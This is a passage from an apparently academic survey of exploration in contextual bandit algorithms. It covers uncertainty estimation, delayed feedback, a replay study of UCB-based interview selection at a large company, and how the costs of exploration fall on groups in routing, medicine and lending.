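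Zhou and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly as √T, but only for extremely wide networks. One step of the proof requires the width to grow with the seventh power of the number of decisions, while the networks in their experiments had 20 or 100 units per layer. The size of the matrix Z is also a problem. It has a row and a column for every weight, so Zhou and colleagues kept only its diagonal in the tests on real data.

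This shortcut can remove the information the bonus depends on. In the hiring example, LinUCB gave a graduate from a factory nearly three times the bonus of a graduate from an office. With only the diagonal of the matrix, the two bonuses would be equal. A network may lose less information, since its gradients can reflect combinations of features. *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards* (2022) describes NeuralUCB as requiring too much computation to be practical, and instead adds random noise to the recorded rewards before training.

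Two other approaches are easier to apply. With an *ensemble*, the bank trains several networks from different random starting points and sets the bonus in proportion to how much their predictions differ. With *dropout*, it trains one network, makes many predictions with a different random set of units switched off each time, and bases the bonus on the spread of those predictions. Zhou and colleagues tested a related method that trains ten networks on resampled data and acts on the predictions of one picked at random. It performed nearly as well as NeuralUCB on some datasets but required more computation.

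### How trustworthy the margins are

The size of the bonus depends heavily on the method. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) compared several methods on the same images of skin lesions. An ensemble and dropout were almost equally accurate, at 92.6% and 92.7%, but the epistemic share of uncertainty was 16% with the ensemble and 39% with dropout. With two other methods, it was about 3% and below 0.1%. If a lender used these methods, the choice between them could determine whether an unusual applicant got a large bonus or almost none.

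A method of estimating uncertainty can also work well for one purpose and badly for another. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen methods on image datasets. Many people had labelled each image, so the researchers could estimate how much of a prediction's error was avoidable. Some methods ranked near the top at recognising unfamiliar images and near the bottom at finding avoidable error, or the reverse. A lender therefore can't assume that software that flags unusual applicants also gives them suitable exploration bonuses.

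Margins are often much too narrow as well. In a robotics study, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), an ensemble of independently trained networks produced intervals that should have contained the true value 68% of the time. At a horizon of 100 steps, they contained it only 15% of the time. A lender could widen such intervals by a constant factor, but it would have to estimate that factor from people it accepted, and the right factor may differ for people it refuses.

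For under-represented groups, the evidence is mostly indirect. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied fifteen tasks with photographs of faces and medical images. Ensembles improved overall performance in every task, but often helped the already advantaged group more. They found that this happened because the networks in an ensemble disagree more about some groups than others. A bonus based on disagreement would therefore differ by group, and the larger bonus wouldn't necessarily go to the group with less data.

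*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) offers a more useful way to identify the source of uncertainty. Its experiment left one kind of handwritten digit out of the training data and gave another kind unreliable labels. One estimate of uncertainty responded mainly to the missing digits, while a second responded to both problems. By comparing the two estimates, a lender might tell whether it is uncertain about a group because it has rarely lent to them, in which case more loans would help, or because their records are unreliable, in which case it needs better records.

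### Confidently wrong about a group

Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on artificial data with a known true curve. Where the curve was hard to learn, the networks made similar errors, partly because of the standard techniques that keep networks from fitting noise. Since the networks agreed, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low, and their errors were counted as randomness in the outcomes. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that such estimates can still be trustworthy for particular cases if they are well calibrated, but it proves that a calibrated estimate can't include this shared error.

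Suppose frequent job changes predict default for most borrowers but not for seasonal farm workers. A network trained mostly on other people may predict a 55% chance of repayment for a farm worker whose true chance is 80%. If ten such networks all give answers between 54% and 56%, their disagreement adds only a tiny bonus, and a bank that requires 70% refuses the loan. PLOT may not help either, because one made-up repayment has little effect when the training data includes thousands of real borrowers with frequent job changes.

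The bank could discover the mistake by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, because those approvals don't depend on the model's margin. Here epsilon-greedy has an advantage over optimism. If the bank approved one in fifty of these applicants and compared predictions with outcomes for each occupation, it would eventually notice that farm workers repay more often than it predicted.

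### Loans that take two years

PLOT assumes that the bank learns each outcome immediately. The outcomes of real loans take months or years to arrive, and the bonus can't shrink in response to those the bank hasn't seen yet.

The bank from the earlier example with three applicants breaks even at a repayment rate of 70%. Suppose it has made ten loans to one group, and six of the borrowers repaid. The group's true rate is also 60%, so each further loan loses 1 on average. Ten members of the group apply every month, and the bank accepts them as long as the upper end of its 95% interval is at least 70%. If the observed rate stays at 60%, the upper end drops below 70% once the bank has 93 outcomes.

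If outcomes arrive at the end of the month, the bank stops after nine months and 90 loans. If they take another 24 months, the interval stays at 60% ± 30 points for the first two years, and the bank stops after 33 months and 330 loans. The delay adds 240 loans, one for each person who applies during the wait, and about 96 of those borrowers default.

Theoretical results follow the same pattern. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) proves that UCB1 keeps its usual guarantee with an added penalty for the delay, and *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025) finds a similar penalty for NeuralUCB. A fixed penalty becomes negligible over enough decisions, but a lender may not make enough of them before its market changes.

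*Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers the harder case in which an adversary chooses the delays. It gives a bound for choosing among a finite set of policies, with one term for ordinary learning and one for delay. For a bank that makes 1,000 accept-or-refuse decisions a month and waits two years for each outcome, the delay term is about 110 times as large as the learning term, ignoring constants.

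The bank could limit its losses by shrinking the bonus as soon as it grants a loan. In the example, it would then stop after 90 loans even with the two-year delay. But if the group's true rate were 80% and its first ten borrowers had been unlucky, the bank would turn away about 160 people before the first new outcomes led it to resume lending.

Bad outcomes also arrive sooner than good ones, because a borrower can default within months but full repayment takes the whole term. If ten people borrow in one month and three default within the first year, the bank's record for that month shows three defaults and no full repayments, although six or seven of the loans may eventually be repaid. A rule that uses each outcome as soon as it arrives would underrate every new group, so the bank should compare loans of the same age.

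### Batches and changing populations

Deciding on many people at once has a similar effect to delay. A UCB rule gives everyone with the same features the same bonus, so it may accept a whole batch of similar applicants when a few would have been enough to learn from.

Another problem with PLOT is that the made-up labels add up. Suppose 4 of 10 similar borrowers repaid. If one new applicant is labelled as repaying, the average rises to 5 out of 11, and the bank refuses the loan. If two apply in the same batch and both are labelled this way, the average rises to 6 out of 12, and the bank accepts both. Whether someone gets a loan can therefore depend on who else is in the batch. Labelling only a small random share of the applicants makes this less likely.

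Populations can also change, sometimes in response to the decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a lender sees outcomes for only one type of person, and those outcomes are all good. Retraining on them pushes the model's weight to the highest value allowed, because the data contain no bad outcomes.

A bonus based on the total number of past outcomes also becomes outdated. After 1,000 loans with a 60% repayment rate, the interval extends only 3 points on either side, so the bank refuses the group at a threshold of 70%. If the group's rate later rises to 80%, the bank won't find out. It could discard outcomes after a few years so that the interval widens again, but it would then lose money again on every refused group whose rate hasn't changed.

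## A test on 88,666 job applications

At one large American company, a UCB rule would have selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews than the company's recruiters did, and it would probably also have found more people the company wanted to hire. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman 2025, printed in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026) found this by applying the rule to the company's past applications. Unlike the hiring models described so far, the study uses real applicants.

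The company, which the paper doesn't name, is in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US firms by revenue. The jobs are in financial analysis, business analysis, data analysis and data science. About 200 people apply for each opening. Recruiters reject about 95% of them based on their online applications, without meeting them. The rest get a first interview, and those who do well have more interviews with potential colleagues, who then vote on whether to make an offer. Only about one interview in ten leads to a hire, and each interview takes skilled employees away from other work.

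Li and colleagues started with 258,527 applications made between 2016 and 2019. They dropped campus recruitment, temporary jobs, duplicates and cancelled postings, which left 88,666. Of these applicants, 58% were Asian, 29% were White and 13% were Black or Hispanic, but Black and Hispanic people made up less than 5% of those hired.

### Three ways of choosing whom to interview

The 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017, which led to 2,617 interviews, served as training data. The comparison covers the 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019. Recruiters chose 2,275 of these applicants for interviews, and each of two algorithms had to choose as many applicants each month as the recruiters did.

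The first algorithm is a logistic regression, a supervised learning model that predicts whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. It uses 106 features, including race, gender, education, work history and the type of job. After every 100 applicants, it adds the new outcomes to its data and recalculates its weights. It is a greedy rule because it never picks an applicant in order to learn from the outcome.

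The second is UCB-GLM, the logistic version of LinUCB, which adds 1.96 times an exploration bonus to the prediction.

Both algorithms learned only from people whom the company had interviewed. Li and colleagues didn't count everyone else as a failure, as some commercial tools do, but their predictions were still weak. Given one interviewee whom the company hired and one whom it didn't, the supervised model ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

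| | Asian | White | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, 2018–2019 | 58% | 29% | 13% | 34% | unknown |
| Recruiters' choices | 57% | 34% | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 56% | 40% | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| UCB | 43% | 33% | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

UCB would have given Black and Hispanic applicants about 340 more of the 2,275 interviews than the recruiters did. Asian applicants would have received about 320 fewer, and White applicants about 20 fewer. A Black or Hispanic applicant had about a 4% chance of an interview with the recruiters, and would have had about a 2% chance with the supervised model and 10% with UCB. UCB would have lowered an Asian applicant's chance from 5.6% to 4.2%.

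### Outcomes for people whom nobody interviewed

The shares by race and gender are simple counts, because the company recorded these details for nearly everyone. The hiring rates in the last column are harder to estimate. If an algorithm picks someone the recruiters turned down, nobody knows how the interview would have gone. Li and colleagues addressed this selective labels problem in three ways.

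They first looked only at the people the company interviewed. To compare the recruiters' preferences with the algorithms', they trained another model to predict whom recruiters would choose and used its score as the recruiters' ranking. They then took the top half of each ranking. The company hired 16.6% of the interviewees who were in the top half only under UCB, compared with 6.3% of those who were there only under the recruiters' ranking.

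The two rankings agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Of the applicants in the top half of at least one ranking, 36% were in the top half of both, compared with 33% for two unrelated rankings. The supervised model and UCB agreed much more often, and where they differed, UCB's picks were hired slightly more often (10.7% against 8.2%).

This comparison could still be unfair to the recruiters, because their skill may lie in rejecting hopeless applicants, who never appear among the interviewees. The second method therefore uses *inverse propensity weighting* to estimate results for everyone an algorithm picked. As in Kilbertus and colleagues' lending method, an outcome counts for more if the person had little chance of being chosen. This method produced the estimates of 32% for the supervised model and 27% for UCB.

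The method works only if the recruiters saw nothing important that is missing from the data. That is plausible here because the company's software reduces applications to standard fields and recruiters generally don't see cover letters. They do see some extra detail, such as a university's name, while the data include only its rank and region. The method also requires that every kind of applicant the algorithms picked had some chance of actually getting an interview, and Li and colleagues found that this held.

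A less visible weakness is that the estimates are based on few people, because only applicants whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose contribute an outcome. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would share about 130 of the 2,275 places, so the 27% could be based on a few dozen hires. That is enough to make an advantage over the recruiters' 10% believable, but not to rank the two algorithms.

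If the estimate is right, the company could have filled the same 230 jobs with about 860 interviews instead of 2,275. It would not have hired 27% of the 2,275 people, because that would have meant about 610 hires and it had a limited number of openings.

### Strict and lenient recruiters

The third method relies on the company having assigned applicants to recruiters at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th.

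The few applicants whom strict recruiters let through did no better in interviews than the many whom lenient recruiters let through, and if anything did slightly worse. They should have done better if recruiters could spot merit that the data don't capture, so this is good support for the assumption behind the weighting.

Li and colleagues also used the random assignment to study borderline applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. They asked whether the company would make more hires if it interviewed more of the borderline applicants with high algorithm scores and fewer of those with low scores.

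| Borderline applicants | Hired, low score | Hired, high score | Black or Hispanic, low score | Black or Hispanic, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by the supervised model | 5.6% | 8.5% | 13.9% | 4.5% |
| Scored by UCB | 6.3% | 8.5% | 6.9% | 9.8% |

The gaps in hiring rates are in the expected direction for both algorithms, but they are small compared with their sampling error. UCB's gap is 2.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.9, so it could easily be chance. So could UCB's gap in the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. The only clear result in the table is that the supervised model's favourites were much less likely to be Black or Hispanic. The borderline cases therefore add little to the evidence that UCB improves hiring, although they don't contradict it.

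### Why a slightly larger bonus had such a large effect

Li and colleagues report that the bonuses for Black and Hispanic applicants were only slightly larger on average. This is evidence against explaining UCB's choices by large bonuses that these applicants received for being rare in the data.

Small differences in average score matter more when a rule picks only the top 6%. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, an average lead of 0.4 standard deviations would be enough for Black and Hispanic applicants, who make up 13% of the pool, to get 24% of the interviews. But a small lead doesn't fully explain the result, because these applicants got only 4% of the interviews under the supervised model. By the same calculation, that share corresponds to an average deficit of about 0.6, so the total difference between the two models is about one standard deviation.

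The weak predictions may partly explain this. A model that barely distinguishes between applicants gives most of them similar predictions, so a modest difference in bonuses can reorder many people. A few applicants may also have received bonuses far above the average. A Black applicant with an ordinary degree and career may get only a small bonus, while one with an unusual degree gets a large one, and a rule that takes the top 6% will pick the second.

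The version of UCB that did not use race, ethnicity or gender gave 14% of its interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants, about their share of applications. So roughly 10 of the 24 percentage points under the full version depended on the model having those features. The other features, such as education, work history and region, were enough to keep their share well above the recruiters' 9.4%.

The change was larger for Asian applicants, whose share of interviews rose from 43% to 63%. Asian is the most common race in these data, so including race had lowered their bonuses. Once race was removed, their less common schools and jobs had more effect on their bonuses. The original model had also given Asian applicants less credit than others for attending a highly ranked university, while the blinded model gave everyone the same credit. White applicants' share of interviews fell from 33% to 23%.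 The estimated hiring rate dropped only slightly.

The comparison doesn't include a supervised model without access to race. The one tested had each applicant's race as an input and could have scored Black applicants lower because of it, so removing race might have raised its 4.2% without any exploration. Part of the gap between the two algorithms may therefore come from letting a greedy rule use race.

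The small training set is another reason for caution. Because hires are rare, Li and colleagues trained both algorithms on balanced samples, half hired applicants and half applicants who were interviewed but not hired. The company made only about 300 hires in the training period, which leaves about 600 records for estimating 106 weights. Fewer than 5% of the hires were Black or Hispanic, so the training data probably included no more than about 15 such hires. Chance could easily have lowered the supervised model's predictions for these groups, and a bonus is meant for cases like this, where there are few examples.

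Finally, the two algorithms ran on different software. The supervised model used a method that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero, with the strength of this effect tuned on the training data. UCB used a separate package for bandit problems. Li and colleagues treat the two as starting from the same predictions, but if the packages fitted the weights differently, some of the difference in who got interviews did not come from optimism. Running the bandit software with a bonus weight of zero would show how much. The researchers have published their data and code, so others could try this.

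### A quota instead of a bonus

A company can interview more Black and Hispanic applicants by reserving places for them. Li and colleagues tested this by requiring the supervised model's selections to match the make-up of the applicant pool in every round of 100 applicants. The estimated hiring rate fell from 32% to about 10%, no better than the recruiters' rate.

They attribute this to timing. Each round had about six interviews, and the quota gave one of them to a Black or Hispanic applicant whether that round's candidates were strong or weak. UCB could choose several in a strong round and none in a weak one. Rounding to one interview in six also raised the quota above the intended 13%, and Black and Hispanic applicants received nearly 19% of the interviews.

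This explanation can't account for the whole drop. Compared with the unrestricted supervised model, the quota moved only about 16% of the interviews from one racial group to another. Even if the company would have hired everyone who lost an interview this way and no one who gained one, the hiring rate would still have been about 15%. The rest of the drop must come from different choices within each group or from noise in the estimates. The result is therefore weak evidence against quotas in general, and a quota applied over a month or a quarter might do much better.

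### Very little learning

In the replay, UCB received results only for applicants it picked whom the recruiters had also interviewed, whereas in a live system it would receive the result of every interview it recommended. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that picks 50 theatre majors when recruiters interviewed only five of them. If those five are typical, the algorithm's estimate is right on average but more uncertain than it would be after 50 interviews. The algorithm therefore keeps giving theatre majors a large bonus and picks too many of them in the next round. If recruiters had chosen the five best, the estimate would also be too high.

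UCB selected about 550 Black and Hispanic applicants to interview, but the recruiters interviewed only about 210 applicants from these groups, not all of whom UCB would have chosen. UCB therefore received no result for at least six in ten of its picks from these groups.

This makes the trend over time hard to interpret. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among UCB's picks didn't fall during the 16 months. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the applicants who got interviews did well enough for the algorithm to keep choosing similar people. But the share would also have stayed high if the algorithm had received too few results to revise its estimates. They respond that recruiters showed no sign of choosing applicants for strengths missing from the data. That makes an inflated estimate less likely, but it doesn't make up for the missing outcomes.

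The hiring rates don't show learning either. The supervised model seemed to get worse over time while UCB stayed level, and by the end they were about equal, but the estimates were too noisy to separate the two. Li and colleagues say they see no evidence of either algorithm learning in this period. So UCB's results on the real data show the immediate effect of adding a bonus to the scores, but not the long-term benefit that is supposed to justify exploration.

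To look for it, Li and colleagues ran simulations with the same applicants but gave every applicant an invented outcome. In the main simulation, Black applicants became steadily more successful during 2018, until the company would have hired all of them by the end of the year. The researchers then checked whom each algorithm, as it stood at different dates, would choose from the people who applied in early 2019.

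UCB responded to the change much sooner. At first it picked Black applicants mainly because of their bonuses, and their success then raised its predictions for the group. For a while it picked fewer of them than it would have on predictions alone, because it was still exploring other groups. By the end it picked Black applicants almost exclusively. The supervised model eventually did the same, but more slowly, because it had selected hardly any Black applicants for interviews at the start.

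The advantage was smaller when Hispanic applicants improved, because the supervised model already selected more of them for interviews. When Asian or White applicants improved, the supervised model learned quickly because these groups were large and provided plenty of data. UCB also learned quickly, but it kept selecting some people from the small groups while its estimates for them were very uncertain.

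Li and colleagues also simulated the opposite change, in which Black or Hispanic applicants became less successful. UCB's predictions for these applicants fell quickly and it interviewed fewer of them, whereas a quota would have kept their numbers up. UCB still interviewed a few in case their success rate changed again.

A real group is unlikely to go from average to perfect in a year, so the simulations are best read as showing that the algorithm works as intended under conditions that make the effect easy to see.

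### What counts as a good applicant

The study measures an applicant's quality by whether they would be hired. That depends on the applicant accepting an offer, and nearly half of those who received one turned it down. The offer also depends on interviewers, who may be prejudiced. If they undervalue Black candidates, UCB will select more Black candidates for interviews at first, then stop doing so after the company rejects them. Exploration can correct a mistaken prediction about whom the interviewers will like, but it can't correct the interviewers' own mistakes.

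Li and colleagues dealt with the first problem by training both algorithms to predict offers instead of hires. Black and Hispanic applicants then got about 15% of UCB's interviews instead of 24%, which was still a larger share than they got from the recruiters (9.4%) or the supervised model (less than 2%). A reasonable change in the definition of success thus reduced UCB's figure by more than a third.

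Data on job performance could help with the second problem, but Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired and promotion records for only 233. People the recruiters' ranking favoured were less likely to get the top rating. UCB's scores had a clear positive link with promotion but not with ratings, and the version trained on offers showed roughly the opposite pattern. The supervised model's scores had no clear link with either measure when it predicted hires, but a positive link with ratings when it predicted offers.

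All of these people got through the existing process. Someone with an unpromising application had to impress the interviewers more to get hired, which could make the recruiters' ranking look worse among hires than it was among applicants. The same distortion would make the algorithms' scores look worse too, so their results are mildly encouraging. But the ratings come from managers at the same company, and they don't cover the hundreds of people whom only UCB would have interviewed.

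### Screening tools that employers already use

The supervised model is closer than UCB to what vendors sell. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies one vendor, pymetrics, which screens applicants by how they play online games. The data cover 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5.

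This procedure gives no bonus for uncertainty. People of a kind the employer has never hired can't appear among the examples of success, and the same game results always produce the same score. The vendor also reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. Their main analyses measure the behavior of these fixed models without comparing them to a rule that explores, so the study can't show whether a bonus would have helped those people.

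Across all positions together, pymetrics recommended Black applicants 90% as often as White ones, which is above the usual US guideline of 80%. But about one in ten individual positions fell below the guideline by a statistically significant margin. The 24% in *Hiring as Exploration* is also a total over several kinds of job and could hide similar differences, so it would be worth checking the UCB results for each kind separately.

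Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that when many employers share a single algorithm, it tends to favour familiar types of candidate and explore too little, while a variety of algorithms gives unfamiliar candidates more openings. They add that one algorithm built from all the others could do at least as well, if anyone could build it in practice. Li and colleagues note that a single company that explores may find good people whom its rivals overlook, but warn that if every company did the same, they would compete for those people and each would gain less.

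### What a live trial would need

Li and colleagues say that the ideal test would randomly assign interview decisions to recruiters, a supervised model or an exploring model. Large randomized experiments are possible in the job market. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two trials with a public employment service in France, in which about 19,000 job seekers in 2022 and 31,000 in 2023 received job recommendations from randomly assigned algorithms. Those algorithms didn't choose whom employers should interview, though.

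If the estimated hiring rates are about right, a trial with about 80 interviews each for UCB and the recruiters would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between UCB's 27% and the recruiters' 10%. Telling UCB's 27% from the supervised model's 32% would take about 1,300 interviews for each, or a year and a half of this company's interviewing. The trial would have to run even longer to show whether what UCB learns eventually makes up the difference.

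## When exploration costs the people it is tried on

Exploration can be a burden in route advice, medicine and law enforcement. When it is, the bonus helps determine who bears it, and that can depend on who else uses the system.

### Two bridges

Raghavan and colleagues illustrate this with a navigation service that directs each user to one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. The other 5% are the minority, of whom 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can take either. The service has a decision to make only for this last group, which is 0.25% of all users.

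Suppose a trip earns 1 if the user arrives on time and 0 otherwise. LinUCB then scores each bridge by its average so far plus a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of trips over it. The table shows the bonuses after the first 100,000 users, 5,000 of them from the minority, when a million users are expected in total. These bonuses are the smallest that the proof by Raghavan and colleagues allows.

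| Who uses the service | Trips over top bridge | Trips over bottom bridge | Bonus for top | Bonus for bottom | Choosers go over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 95,000 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.11 | Bottom |
| Minority only | 250 | 4,750 | 0.47 | 0.11 | Top |

If the two bridges are about equally good, the bonuses determine the choice, and the choosers take whichever bridge other people use less. The majority's presence therefore pushes them toward the bottom bridge, which is the wrong choice if the top bridge is slightly better and the right one if the bottom bridge is.

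Raghavan and colleagues prove this for bridges whose success rates differ by 1/√T, where T is the number of users. If the top bridge is better, the minority's regret stays constant as T grows when the minority uses the service alone, but is of order √T when the majority uses it too. If the bottom bridge is better, the minority's regret is of order √T when it uses the service alone and constant when the majority uses it too.

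No algorithm can match the better of these two results in both cases. With a million users, the success rates are 50% and 49.9%. The observed success rate for the bottom bridge would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points even after 50,000 trips, so the data barely indicate which bridge is better. Any algorithm, including one that ignores the majority's data, therefore behaves much the same in both cases and must send many choosers over the worse bridge in at least one of them. LinUCB's constant regret in the favourable cases is luck, since a rule of always taking the bottom bridge would do just as well when that bridge is better.

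The harm in this example is small. A million users include about 2,500 choosers, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points makes at most two or three of them late. A larger difference does more harm, but for a shorter time. If everyone uses the service and the top bridge is better by 10 percentage points, the bonus keeps sending choosers over the bottom bridge for roughly the first 66,000 users. These include about 160 choosers, of whom about 16 are late because of it.

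Those 16 delays are avoidable. After 10,000 users, the service has data from about 500 trips over the bottom bridge, nearly all by people with no alternative, which is enough to detect a 10-point gap. A greedy rule would use this information, but LinUCB keeps exploring because its bonus depends only on how much data exists, not on whether more will arrive without exploration.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, reply that in the long run the majority can only help the minority. For any fixed gap, people without a choice keep supplying data on both bridges, so the choosers eventually have nothing left to explore. Without the majority, only choosers take the top bridge, and if it is the worse one, the service has to keep testing it on them. But with a gap of one percentage point, the misdirection in the example would last for more than six million users,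 and the roads would probably have changed by then.

### Letting others explore

Someone who can watch others explore may hardly need to explore at all. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, compare a decision-maker who learns only from their own results with a free rider who also observes someone else. Their examples include a drug company that gets access to its competitors' research findings and a diner who reads restaurant ratings.

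The Lai and Robbins bound implies that even a good learner who learns only from their own choices and results has regret that grows at least logarithmically. Jung and colleagues prove that a free rider who watches a UCB player has constant regret. The free rider doesn't need to see the player's results, because UCB chooses the best option far more often than the others, so the free rider can eventually tell which one is best from the choices alone. In the earlier hiring example, the losses of a firm using UCB1 never stopped growing. A rival that copied the firm's preferences would make some early mistakes, but its total loss would level off.

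Free riding is harder when the best option differs from person to person. The free rider then needs to know the other people's features and results as well as their choices. The guarantee also requires that the free rider's features be a combination of the others' features, with small weights, so it doesn't cover a patient with a genetic variant that no earlier patient had. And if everyone waits for someone else to explore, nobody learns anything, which was the problem in Komiyama and Noda's hiring market.

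### Sharing the cost by bargaining

When one institution decides for everyone, it can choose how to divide the exploration among groups. Baek and Farias give an example that can be read as a choice of drugs for two groups of patients. Patients in group A can take a shared drug or drug 2, and patients in group B can take the shared drug or drug 3. The average benefit is 0 for the shared drug, 0.5 for drug 2 and 0.7 for drug 3, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The shared drug is the worse choice for both groups, but the doctors have to try it to find that out.

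The shared drug is worse for a patient than the best alternative by 0.5 in group A and 0.7 in group B. Ruling it out takes about 2 ln T/Δ² trials by the Lai and Robbins bound, where Δ is that difference. With T = 3,000, group A would need about 64 trials on its own and group B only 33, because a larger difference is easier to detect. If the groups pool their data, 64 trials are enough for both.

| Arrangement | Trials on A | Trials on B | Loss to A | Loss to B | Total loss |
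|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 64 | 33 | 32 | 23 | 55 |
| Pooled data, UCB | 64 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Pooled data, bargaining solution | 48 | 16 | 24 | 11 | 35 |

These figures come from long-run formulas, so they are only approximate for 3,000 patients.

UCB runs almost all the trials of the shared drug on group A. While nobody takes the drug, its upper bound rises slowly. Once the bound passes 0.5, the next patient from group A gets the drug, and the new result lowers the bound again. The bound therefore almost never reaches 0.7, where a patient from group B would get the drug. Baek and Farias prove that in their basic model, under every rule with the lowest possible long-run regret, the group whose best option is worst gains nothing from pooling. Group A is no worse off than it would be alone, but all the benefit goes to group B, which already had the better drug.

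Baek and Farias propose dividing the trials more fairly by using the bargaining solution that John Nash published in 1950. Each group's gain is the loss it avoids compared with learning alone, and the solution is the division that maximizes the product of the gains. If group B takes a share s of the 64 trials, A gains 32s and B gains 23 − 45s. The product is largest when s is about a quarter.

Nash showed that only this solution meets four conditions:

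- No other division would make one group better off without making another worse off.
- Groups in identical positions get identical gains.
- Changing the units in which a group's gains are measured doesn't change the outcome.
- Removing divisions that nobody would have picked doesn't change the outcome either.

The solution divides the savings from pooling, not the total loss, so group A still loses more than twice as much as group B. It also increases the total loss, by about 10% in the table, because some trials move to patients who lose more from each trial. When Baek and Farias simulated the same example for 3,000 rounds, the total loss rose by 4.7%.

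Their algorithm, PF-UCB, carries out this division by limiting each group's share of the exploration:

1. It estimates from the data so far what share of the trials of each inferior option each group should bear.
2. When a patient arrives, it looks for an available option that has the highest upper bound for at least one group. It gives the patient that option if the patient's group hasn't yet exceeded its share of the trials.
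3. Otherwise it gives the patient the option with the best current estimate.

Baek and Farias also apply the idea to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They divided the records of 5,700 patients into three racial groups, labelled A, B and C. The groups' respective gains from pooling were 23.7, 69.2 and 7.6 under the most efficient rule, and 25.6, 49.4 and 24.6 under the bargaining solution. Group C's gain more than tripled, while the total fell by only 0.8%. When they divided the patients into two age groups instead, the total fell by about 6%.

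These results are encouraging, but they come from formulas that use the true effect of each dose, which a hospital wouldn't know at the start. The loss from fairness can also be much larger. In randomly generated problems with three groups, the bargaining solution typically gave up 7% of the savings. In a design meant to be unfavourable, it gave up 33% with three groups and 52% with fifty.

### Loans that leave the borrower worse off

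A borrower who defaults on a loan can end up worse off than someone the bank refused. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this through credit scores, which rise after repayment and fall after default. They define *active harm* to a group as a lending policy lowering the group's average score.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150. A borrower with repayment probability p can expect a change of 75p − 150(1 − p), which is positive if p is above two thirds. The bank from the earlier example gains 3 on a repaid loan and loses 7 on a default, so it breaks even at p = 0.70.

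| Chance of repayment | Bank's expected profit | Borrower's expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | +0.5 | +19 |
| 0.68 | −0.2 | +3 |
| 0.60 | −1.0 | −15 |

Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is stricter than the borrower's own interests require, as it is here. A bank that maximises profit and predicts correctly then never does active harm, because it refuses everyone whose score would be likely to fall. They don't study exploration, but their model implies that this safeguard is lost when a bank lends below its break-even point to learn. Loans to people with a repayment probability between 0.67 and 0.70 cost the bank money but still help the borrowers on average. Below 0.67, the loans also harm the borrowers on average.

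Delayed outcomes make this worse. In the earlier example of a group that repays 60% of its loans, a two-year delay led the bank to make 240 more loans before it stopped. Each loan would lower the borrower's score by 15 points on average, and the borrowers who default, about 96 of them, would lose 150 points each, which could make it harder for them to borrow elsewhere.

Rules that require equal treatment of groups can do similar damage. Liu and colleagues prove that requiring a bank to approve the same share of each group can lower the average score of the group the rule is meant to protect. This is most likely when that group is small, because the bank can then equalise the rates at lower cost by lending more to the small group than by lending less to the large one.

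They also find that extra lending is more likely to help if the bank underestimates how well a group repays. Exploration is meant for this case. But an upper bound depends on how uncertain the bank is, not on the direction of its error, so it also leads to loans for groups whose repayment the bank overestimates.

Liu and colleagues propose instead that the bank maximise the group's average score while limiting how much profit it gives up. This suggests where to set a minimum prediction for exploratory loans, such as the second cutoff in *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*. With the numbers above, the minimum would be two thirds. An applicant with a prediction of 0.68 ± 0.10 could get an exploratory loan, but one with 0.62 ± 0.15 could not, although both upper bounds are above 0.70.

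Credit scores also measure only part of how a lending decision affects an applicant. In the main version of the model, a refusal doesn't change the applicant's score, so someone who can't buy a home or start a business appears to have lost nothing. Liu and colleagues note that the model could include this harm, and that wrongful refusals already appear in it as a widening gap between groups.

### Audits of people who are hard to predict

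Tax audits burden the people selected from the start. Henderson and colleagues used the tax agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different rules for selecting returns to audit. Each rule chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. All choices in the first two years were random.

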